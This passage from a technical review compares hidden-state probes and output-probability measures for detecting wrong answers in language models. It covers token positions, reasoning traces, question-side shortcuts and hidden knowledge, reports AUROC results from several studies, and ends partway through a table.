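The better of the two positions depends somewhat on the task. With Mistral-7b-instruct, the token after the answer matches or slightly beats the answer token on all five datasets of factual questions, by at most 0.01. On tasks that require choosing between given options, the answer token scores higher, with 0.92 against 0.88 on Winobias and 0.84 against 0.80 on Winogrande. The peak therefore extends at least one token past the answer.

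Output probabilities follow a different pattern. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators have marked the stretches of text that conflict with the source material or have no basis in it. There were between 1,395 and 1,953 such stretches for each of four models, and their median length was six to eight tokens. For every token, the researchers calculated the entropy of the model's prediction:

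H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when it spreads the probability over many tokens. Snel and Oh used this and similar measures to distinguish marked tokens from unmarked ones. Entropy gave an AUROC close to 0.8 at the first token of a marked stretch, but at later tokens every measure did only slightly better than guessing.

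This is probably because the first token largely determines the rest. The prediction may be very uncertain before "New", but after it "Haven" can be almost certain, even if the answer is wrong. Entropy therefore shows the uncertainty when the first token is chosen, while a hidden-state probe can use what the model computes later, once the whole name is available to compare with the question.

The two measures also use different hidden states. The entropy of the first answer token comes from the state just before the answer, while a probe at the last answer token uses a state that reflects the whole answer.

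The figure of 0.8 may overstate how well entropy detects errors. Snel and Oh compared the first token of each marked stretch with all unmarked tokens, many of which are predictable words such as "of". The first word of a true claim may also be hard to predict. The scores also varied greatly between responses. Snel and Oh expected hidden states to strengthen the first token's advantage, but Orgad and colleagues found the opposite for short answers. The two studies used different texts and definitions of error, though, and neither team ran both measures on the same tokens.

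### Output confidence at the answer

Output-confidence scores also often improve when calculated from the exact answer tokens alone. The table shows the AUROC of the minimum logit, first over the whole response and then over the exact answer. The last column repeats the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Dataset | Minimum logit, whole response | Minimum logit, exact answer | Probe, last exact answer token |
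|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Math | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

On TriviaQA and Math, part of the benefit of using the exact answer does not come from hidden states. If a probe at the answer were compared with a confidence score over the whole response, the probe's lead would reflect both a better position and a better measure. On Math with Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe leads by 0.41 in that comparison, but by 0.21 when the confidence score is also restricted to the answer.

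On Winobias, restricting the logits to the exact answer tokens doesn't improve the minimum logit for either model and makes the mean logit slightly worse for both. On Winogrande, the minimum logit drops more, from about 0.6 to 0.48 for both models. In these tasks the model chooses between two nouns already in the sentence, and on Winobias it often follows a gender stereotype. It may be just as confident in a stereotyped mistake as in a right answer, so the probability of the chosen word is a poor indicator of correctness.

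The probe scores above 0.9 on Winobias. Its training examples come from the same dataset, so it could have learned which combinations of profession and pronoun the model usually gets wrong. That would help detect mistakes, but it would be a narrower ability than recognising wrong answers in general.

Orgad and colleagues got mixed results when they applied P(True), the method of asking the model whether its answer is true, to the exact answer. The score for Mistral-7b-instruct rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.45 to 0.40 on Winobias. The score for Llama-3-8b-instruct stayed at 0.73 on TriviaQA and rose from 0.59 to 0.63 on Winobias.

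In the appendix, simple confidence scores sometimes match the probe. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens has an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the probe at the last of those tokens. For base Llama, both score 0.82. So for these models on trivia questions, a probe on the hidden states predicts correctness no better than a score calculated from the output probabilities, once the answer's location is known.

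One appendix result, in which the probe loses by a much wider margin, is hard to take at face value. For base Mistral on NLI, the mean logit over the exact answer tokens scores 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the probe at the last answer token. But the mean probability over the same tokens scores 0.02, an almost perfect reversal, and the minimum and maximum of both quantities score about 0.5. This may be because the labels "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" have different numbers of tokens, so the averages mostly reflect which label the model wrote.

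### Letting the detector choose its tokens

In all these experiments, the researchers chose in advance which tokens to read. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, instead trained a detector to find the useful tokens. They objected that prompted extraction makes detection quality depend on the ability of the extracting model.

Their detector, a small neural network called HaMI, gives every token in a response an error score f(h) based on its hidden state. The score for the whole response is the average of the k highest token scores, where

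k = ⌊0.1 × l⌋ + 1

and l is the number of tokens in the response. The brackets mean rounding down, so a ten-token response uses its two highest scores. Training raises this average for wrong responses and lowers it for right ones. A second term in the training objective penalises large differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens. The researchers label only whole responses as right or wrong, so nothing tells the detector where the answer is.

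In the examples that Niu and colleagues show, the highest-scoring tokens are in or near the exact answer. This is some independent support for the peak, since the detector used no definition of an exact answer, but a few examples cannot establish how often the highest scores fall there.

The researchers also replaced the learned selection with a fixed position and measured the AUROC again:

| Model | Dataset | First generated token | Second-to-last token | Last generated token | Learned selection |
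|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

Learned selection does best every time, but it beats the last generated token by only about 0.02 on average. Orgad and colleagues gained 0.14 on TriviaQA with Mistral-7b-instruct by using the exact answer instead of the last generated token.

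The gain may be smaller because the responses were short, averaging between 10 and 17.5 tokens, so the last token was never far from the answer. HaMI also multiplies each hidden state by a factor that depends on how closely several sampled answers to the same question agree in meaning. This adds the same information about correctness at every position, which probably reduces the differences between positions. Niu and colleagues did not include the exact answer token among their fixed positions, so their results do not show whether learning which token to use works better than extracting the answer first.

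## How far the peak holds in longer answers, other languages and reasoning traces

Orgad and colleagues found their peak in responses to questions with one short answer. Models also write summaries that can contain several unrelated errors, and reasoning models may propose and reject many answers before they settle on one. It is less clear whether the signal concentrates at particular tokens in such texts. A change of model, labels or classifier can shift an AUROC by more than a change of token does, so the useful comparisons are between positions within one study.

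### Short answers that run on

Finding the exact answer tokens usually takes a reference answer or a second call to a language model. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the last token of the first sentence, where models often state a short answer. A simple rule finds the first full stop that doesn't belong to an abbreviation, a decimal number or someone's initials. The researchers trained one small neural network on the hidden state at that token and another on the hidden state at the last generated token, using five question-answering datasets and cutting every response off at 30 tokens. The table gives the AUROC for two instruct models.

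| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, last generated token | Llama-3.1-8B, end of first sentence | Mistral-7B, last generated token | Mistral-7B, end of first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

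The average gain is 0.15 for Llama and only about 0.02 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models do after answering. Mistral usually stops at the end of its first sentence, so the two positions are often nearly the same token. Llama tends to keep writing until it reaches the length limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station is, it answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated this in a full sentence, and was partway through repeating it again when the limit cut it off. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the last token of that response reads the model's state after it has changed its answer.

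Stopping at the first sentence also helped detectors that don't use hidden states. Predictive entropy measures the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of several sampled answers, and its average AUROC for Llama rose from 0.58 to 0.76. So some of the benefit comes from discarding irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues found that text after the answer can weaken the signal at the last token, but because they did not test the exact answer token, it remains unclear whether the signal is strongest on the words of the answer or a little later.

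### Hindi, English and a mixture of the two

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, compared the last prompt token with the last answer token in three languages, including Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. Singh could not obtain natural Hinglish examples, so he took 2,242 Hindi questions with their source passages and replaced some of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones, aiming for 40 per cent. He prompted the models to give only a short, direct answer, so the last token was normally at or near the exact answer.

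| Language | Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, answer | Mistral-7B, prompt | Mistral-7B, answer | Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.755 | 0.894 | 0.771 | 0.837 |
| Hindi | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.983 |
| Hinglish | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.893 | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.981 |

The answer token scores higher in all nine comparisons. The English gains of 0.04, 0.14 and 0.07 are more reliable than the Hindi and Hinglish ones, because very few Hindi and Hinglish answers counted as correct. In Hindi, Mistral had only 17 correct answers out of 2,242. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so a right answer in English to a Hindi question would have counted as wrong. A probe could then score well by detecting the form of the response.

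The probe also performed better at the answer token when Singh trained it on Hindi or English and tested it on Hinglish, in all six combinations of model and training language. But the Hinglish questions are the Hindi ones with some words replaced, so the Hindi training data contained a version of every test question. This makes the scores a weak test of transfer between languages. The overlap matters less for the comparison of positions, since both had the same advantage.

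### How much is available before the answer

A peak at the answer can only be as tall as the distance between what the answer reveals and what the prompt already revealed. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, measured this with a classifier that does not depend on one position. It takes a weighted average of the hidden states h(j) of all the prompt tokens:

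h̄ = Σ α(j) · h(j), where α(j) is proportional to exp(q·h(j))

The classifier learns which tokens to emphasise by learning the vector q. For each question, it is trained to predict the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong. The researchers also trained a classifier of the same kind to run after the model had answered. Averaged over five models, the AUROC on SQuAD was 0.78 before the answer and 0.82 after it. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts, it was 0.65 before and 0.72 after. On Natural Questions, it was 0.73 both times.

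Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that the advantage of waiting for the answer grows as answers get longer and the reasoning more complex. The HotpotQA result is consistent with their claim about reasoning. But the questions in all three datasets have short answers, so the experiment hardly tests the effect of length.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe. Applied before the model answered, this method beat an ordinary linear probe at the second-to-last token of the response in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The inserted vectors change what the model computes, so the two probes differ in method as well as position. Still, the result suggests that the score of one simple probe may not measure how much information a token contains.

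### Responses judged against a source text

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) presents the clearest case against a peak at one fixed token. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data in which annotators marked text that the source material does not support. A response counts as bad if it contains any marked text.

The probe used the hidden states of a separate model, which the researchers call the observer, rather than those of the models that wrote the responses. The observer processed the source, the question and the finished response without generating anything. The researchers compared three ways to get a single vector from the observer's hidden states, using 5,000 training responses and the best layer for each.

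| Hidden state used | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

The average beat the second-to-last token by at least 0.10 for every observer. When the researchers held the layer fixed, it beat every individual position they tried in all 28 combinations of layer and observer.

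One likely reason is that these responses have no single answer. In the RAGTruth responses that Snel and Oh analysed for Llama-2-13b, 697 of the marked stretches were the first in their response and 980 came later. An error near the beginning may be a hundred tokens from the end, and nothing in particular requires the model to carry information about it that far. The average includes the state at every error. It also dilutes each one, since a seven-token stretch makes up less than 5 per cent of a 150-token response, but this evidently does less harm than reading the state in the wrong place.

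It may also matter whether the model is writing the answer or only observing it. A model that is writing has to choose each word, and its uncertainty about that choice can leave traces in the surrounding states. An observer only predicts the next token of someone else's text. Its input doesn't include a request to judge the answer, so there is little reason to expect a judgment of correctness to form at the end of the response.

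Averaging should also help a probe recognise which model wrote a response, because style is spread over the whole text. This can improve the probe's ranking, since the share of responses with unsupported text runs from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4 to 55.8 per cent for Mistral-7B. For the largest observer, the finished detector scored 0.894 on all responses together but 0.857 when Rathmayr and colleagues scored each writing model's responses separately and took the mean. Style therefore explains some of the performance but not most of it. Length explains even less, because comparing only responses of similar length lowered the score only to 0.881.

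The score for the last prompt token is oddly low. Rathmayr and colleagues expected it to be near chance because this token comes before the response. But in their test set, the share of bad responses is 17.8 per cent for one kind of task and 64.3 per cent for another, and a probe that only told the three tasks apart would score about 0.73. Either the 5,000 training responses came mostly from one task, or the probe failed to use available information. If the probe failed, the score for the second-to-last token could be too low as well.

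The study also did not read the hidden states at the most interesting position, the unsupported text itself, although RAGTruth marks where that text is. The results therefore show only that averaging is better than two fixed positions, and the signal could still be strongest at the errors.

### Names and dates in long text

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled each named entity in a response, such as a person, date or citation, instead of giving the whole response a single score. They asked models for long, detailed answers on thousands of subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking evidence. The researchers treated the last two as errors.

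A linear probe gives every token a score. Labels for whole entities are too coarse for training it, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

L = (1 − ω) · L(tokens) + ω · L(entities)

The first penalty applies to the score of every token. The second applies only to the highest score within each entity, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag a false entity, while every token of a true one must score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all the tokens and then concentrates on the most informative token in each entity. In testing, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

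The table shows the AUROC of this probe and of the best of three measures based on output probabilities. The probe was not trained on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, best output measure | Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | Llama-3.3-70B, best output measure | Llama-3.3-70B, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.714 | 0.867 |
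| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.864 |

The probe clearly does best on long text, where a hidden state at a name evidently contains information about whether the name is right. On short answers from the smaller model, the entropy of the output does slightly better. The study doesn't show that the signal peaks at the entities, because Obeso and colleagues did not compare entities with other positions. They designed the training around the earlier finding that a few tokens carry most of the signal.

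Claude's labelling errors limit what any probe could achieve. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84 per cent of them. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81 per cent of the errors but also flagged 16 per cent of the unaltered entities. Even a version of the probe that slightly modified the language model to improve detection caught only about 70 per cent of false entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of true ones.

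The result on MATH suggests that the probe learned something broader than how to spot made-up names. But worked solutions have no entities to label, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. That score doesn't show where in the solution the token was. A longer solution also has more chances to contain a high score, so if models write more when they are struggling, the maximum would partly measure length.

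Probes transferred better from long text to short answers than the reverse. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than one trained on long text. A probe trained on long text lost less than 0.05 on short answers. Short answers contain one labelled entity each, so they give a probe little training in ignoring the many true names in a long passage.

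Obeso and colleagues also tested probes on text from models other than the one the probes were trained on, so the detecting model was an observer. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The signal at particular words can therefore be strong even when a model reads text it did not write. This suggests that the lack of a single answer explains the RAGTruth result better than the use of an observer does.

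Some errors can't be traced to a particular word, even in principle. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false, but Marie Curie and Paris both exist, and changing either name could make the sentence true. If the sentence answers a question about where Curie was born, "Paris" is the error, but in free text there is no question to determine which name is wrong. Obeso and colleagues describe such errors as the main limitation of their approach, and their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase because no single name was at fault.

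Snel and Oh found that the advantage of entropy at the first token of an unsupported stretch also held for the second and later stretches in a response. In a long text, then, the model's uncertainty seems to rise again at the start of each error.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final response, and often reaches an answer, rechecks it and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed these intermediate answers in six open models, most of them smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

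A new chunk of reasoning began at each paragraph containing an expression such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer in each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. Chunks without an answer were merged with a neighbouring chunk that had one. The probe read the last layer at the chunk's last token, which comes after the answer but not necessarily right after it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on simpler arithmetic problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

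To see when the signal appears, the researchers also probed this model on MATH at the ends of earlier paragraphs, again training the probe to predict whether the next answer was correct. Chunks on MATH averaged about 615 tokens.

| Position in the chunk | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the way | 65% |
| Halfway | 69% |
| 95 per cent of the way | 74% |
| Highest point, near the end | 79% |

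Accuracy rises by only four points between the first tenth and the middle, and by about five in the last twentieth. This resembles the rise towards the answer in short responses. The percentages are less informative than this pattern because about 77 per cent of the intermediate answers were correct, so a classifier that always guessed "correct" would nearly match the highest accuracy. Such guessing cannot raise the AUROC, which showed the same pattern.

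The late rise has more than one possible cause. By the last few lines of a calculation, the answer may be nearly complete, so the state there can reflect most of its content. The model also uses its last layer to choose the next token, and the paragraph after a chunk often opens with "Wait" or something like it, so the probe may partly detect that the model is about to question its answer. Zhang and colleagues found a rise towards the end of the chunk, but they did not compare the answer's own tokens with those that follow, so their result does not show whether the signal peaks at the answer.

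The researchers could still use this information to shorten the model's reasoning. When they stopped the model at the first answer that the probe gave at least a 0.9 probability of being correct, it generated 19 per cent fewer tokens on MATH with no loss of accuracy.

Some of the signal is present much earlier. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. Simple surface features scored 0.515, and a classifier trained on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens scored 0.641. These figures are imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and the study found that hidden states do not beat every method that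 reads the visible text. Still, a probe this early can only be forecasting correctness, so part of the signal found at the answer may already exist before the answer is stated.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a further problem with reading states just before an answer. If a model is about to write "perhaps 12" but will later settle on 15, a probe trained to read the final answer may instead detect 12 because it comes next. The study trains a second probe at the same position to predict the candidate about to appear, and checks whether the first probe finds anything more. These probes concern which answer the model will give, but probes for whether the answer is right face the same problem. If right answers in a dataset tend to be neat whole numbers, a probe that detects an upcoming neat number will beat chance without finding any sign that the model has checked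 its work.

### When to expect a peak

A distinct peak is most likely when the question asks for a single piece of information and the correctness label depends only on what the model gives for it. The response also needs enough other text for the signal to differ between positions, so a one-word answer is too short.

A biography or a medical answer is more likely to have many small peaks, one for each doubtful name or figure, than a single peak. To find them, a probe needs labels for each name or figure. If there is only one label for the whole text, it is safer to average over the tokens or take the highest one. Which of these works better depends on whether the errors are few and local or spread throughout the text. A summary that leaves out an essential fact has no wrong word at which a peak could form.

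In a reasoning trace, the truthfulness signal should rise at each proposed answer, and each of those answers needs its own correctness label. If every token instead gets the final answer's label, a probe that correctly detects an early mistake will be marked wrong whenever the model later fixes that mistake.

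## Whether the signal concerns the answer given or the question asked

A probe at the exact answer token can draw on both the question and the answer, but it can score well by using the question alone. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of the easy questions in a dataset right and 30 per cent of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A probe that only distinguished easy questions from hard ones would reach an AUROC of 0.81. It would still give the same score to right and wrong answers to the same question, such as "Hartford" and "New Haven" for the capital of Connecticut.

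### What the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several features of a question that predict errors. One is its subject. When Llama-3-8B answered questions from the ParaRel dataset, its accuracy was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so a probe could predict errors well just by recognising the subject. Another is its form, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time. Faulty reference answers can also make errors predictable. If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a probe can learn to expect errors on similar questions.

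Seo and colleagues separate information about the question, which would be the same for any model, from information about the model itself, such as whether it has learned the fact. They estimate the score a detector could reach using only the information about the question and subtract it from the detector's actual score. They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on the question.

Their analysis concerns predictions made before the model answers. Even a probe that perfectly detected which facts a model had learned would not necessarily evaluate the answer, because it could predict an error whenever the model lacked the fact. Comparing token positions doesn't show whether a probe evaluates the answer either. Orgad and colleagues' probe usually did better at the answer than at the last prompt token, but each question had only one answer, so the later state may just contain a better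 estimate of the question's difficulty. A decisive test has to hold the question fixed and vary the answer.

### Five patterns in thirty samples

Orgad and colleagues had each model answer every question 30 times with random sampling, then sorted the questions into types by the pattern of answers. The examples in the table come from Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA. The last column gives the range of AUROC over four models for a probe that predicts the type from the hidden state at the model's most probable answer.

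| Type | Rule | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines at least half the time | | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | The clothing part that classifies workers as white or blue: "collar" 30 times | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | The Welsh town that became a World Heritage Site in 2000: "Caerleon" 29 times, "Blaenavon" (right) once | 0.59–0.67 |
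| Two competing answers | Gives a right and a wrong answer at least 5 times each, with counts at most 5 apart | The letter missing from the names of all US states: "Q" (right) 15 times, "X" 15 times | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | Gives more than 10 different answers | The author of *The Kill List*: "Frederick Forsyth" (right) once, plus 21 other names | 0.84–0.90 |

A question can belong to more than one type. The type describes what a model does over 30 runs, so the hidden state at a single answer evidently contains information about how the other runs would turn out. This information concerns the question and the model together, and it need not indicate whether this particular answer is right.

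The probe recognises the "many answers" category well, probably because the model's uncertainty is easy to detect. It does much worse on "consistently incorrect", where the model shows little sign of doubt and repeats the same mistake, so a user can't find the error by asking again.

On Winobias, the pronoun test, the probe predicts "consistently incorrect" with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. But each question has only two plausible answers, so a question that is not consistently correct is usually consistently incorrect. For both Mistral models, the probe's AUROC is identical for "consistently correct" and "consistently incorrect".

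### Choosing among the thirty

The researchers then used their correctness probe to score all 30 answers to a question and picked the one with the highest score. They compared the accuracy of this choice with that of a random choice from the 30, a majority vote, and greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

If a probe used only the question, it would give all 30 answers the same score and do no better than choosing at random. Majority vote is a harder comparison because the model gives its more probable answers more often, so a probe that detected only an answer's probability should do about as well as the vote.

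| Model | Task | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7b | Math | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7b | Winobias | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8b | TriviaQA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8b | Math | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8b | Winobias | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
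| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Winobias | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The probe beats random choice in all 12 cases, so part of its signal concerns the answer. It beats majority vote in nine. On trivia questions with the two base models, it does no better than majority vote, so those results are no evidence that it detects more than how probable an answer is.

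The average hides large differences between types of question. These are the results for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA:

| Type of question | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right one appears | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Many answers, right one appears | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

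In the last three rows, the probe beats random choice by 33 to 38 points. For the question about the Welsh town, it picked "Blaenavon", which appeared once, over "Caerleon", which appeared 29 times. On questions that the model mostly answers correctly, the probe barely improves on greedy decoding and does ten points worse than majority vote, because it sometimes picks a rare wrong answer over a common right one.

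The researchers needed the right answers to sort the questions into these rows, so a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which row a question belongs to. Majority vote scores 0 in the second row by definition. Over all the questions, the probe scores four points higher than the vote. Some of that difference may come from questions the model usually refuses to answer, where choosing any actual answer is better than choosing a refusal. The probe scored 0.28 on these questions, while random choice scored 0.06.

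### Hidden knowledge

The probe in this experiment learned from one answer per question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe trained this way may learn whether the model knows the answer to a question, because most right answers belong to questions whose answers the model knows and most wrong ones to questions whose answers it doesn't. That would be little help in choosing between two answers to the same question. They did not test whether this happens.

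They avoided the risk by training the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Each question then appears once with each label, so the probe can't predict the label from the question alone.

Their aim was to define what it means for a model to know a fact and to measure whether it knows more than it expresses. For a question q and a scoring method S, they define knowledge as

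K(q) = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (number of pairs)

where each pair combines one right answer with one plausible wrong answer. This is almost the same as an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. When K equals 1, the model has full knowledge of the fact according to that method. The complete definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, though the experiments used only one.

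A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing. A larger model from another family judged which answers were correct. They compared an internal method, a linear probe, with three external ones: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked.

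One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six answers were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
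| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones. But even "Volvo Buses" scores below 0.5, so an error detector with the usual threshold would reject every answer in the table. A probe can be good at ranking the answers to one question and bad at deciding which answers to accept across many questions, or the reverse.

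The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. It beat the best external method, which was always P(True), by an average of 40 per cent in relative terms, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. Llama's gap is small because P(True) worked well for it. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the experiment tested only three, so a better way of asking the model might narrow the gap.

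The probe could also have learned to separate right answers from wrong ones by their probability, because the right answers in its training data came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from high-temperature sampling. The test results make this unlikely. For 7.2 per cent of questions on average, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. A probe that followed probability would have ranked it near the bottom, though a learned association between the subject and the name might be enough to put it at the top.

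Hidden knowledge was hard to use in practice. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding to 23.7 per cent, while choosing the most probable sample gave 22.3 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues did not report the same comparison for P(True). When they added the reference answer to the samples, choosing by probe score gave 32.0 per cent, so much of the difficulty lies in getting the model to produce the right answer at all.

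### Blocking, swapping and removing the question

These experiments establish that a probe can distinguish between answers to one question. They don't show whether it does so by relating the answer to the question, or by noticing something about the answer itself. Luo and colleagues investigated this with 12 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. They trained an ordinary linear probe for correctness and then interfered with the question in three ways:

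1. **Blocking.** They identified the key tokens of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" For a probe at layer k, they set the attention weights from all later tokens to these key tokens to zero in layers 1 to k. They then applied the probe again and checked whether its verdict had changed.
2. **Swapping.** They replaced the subject of the question with the subject of another question and left the answer alone. They used only answers that had been right, so the swap should normally make them wrong.
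3. **Removing.** They deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone.

They call a case question-anchored if blocking changes the probe's prediction, and answer-anchored if it doesn't. Swapping also changed the prediction much more often in question-anchored cases. Removing the question shifted the probe's probabilities substantially in these cases, but made little difference in answer-anchored ones. Blocking or swapping randomly chosen question tokens had much smaller effects, so disrupting the text does not by itself explain the results.

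The model's answers were more accurate in question-anchored cases. On PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts, these cases tended to involve more popular people and things. Luo and colleagues infer that the truthfulness signal depends on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and comes from patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

### Whether there are two kinds of case

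The sorting rule could produce two groups even if every case worked the same way. It looks only at whether the verdict crosses the threshold, so predictions that start close to the threshold flip easily. Suppose that blocking the question lowers the probe's total, w·h + b, by 2 in every case:

| Total before | Total after | Probability before | Probability after | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Question-anchored |
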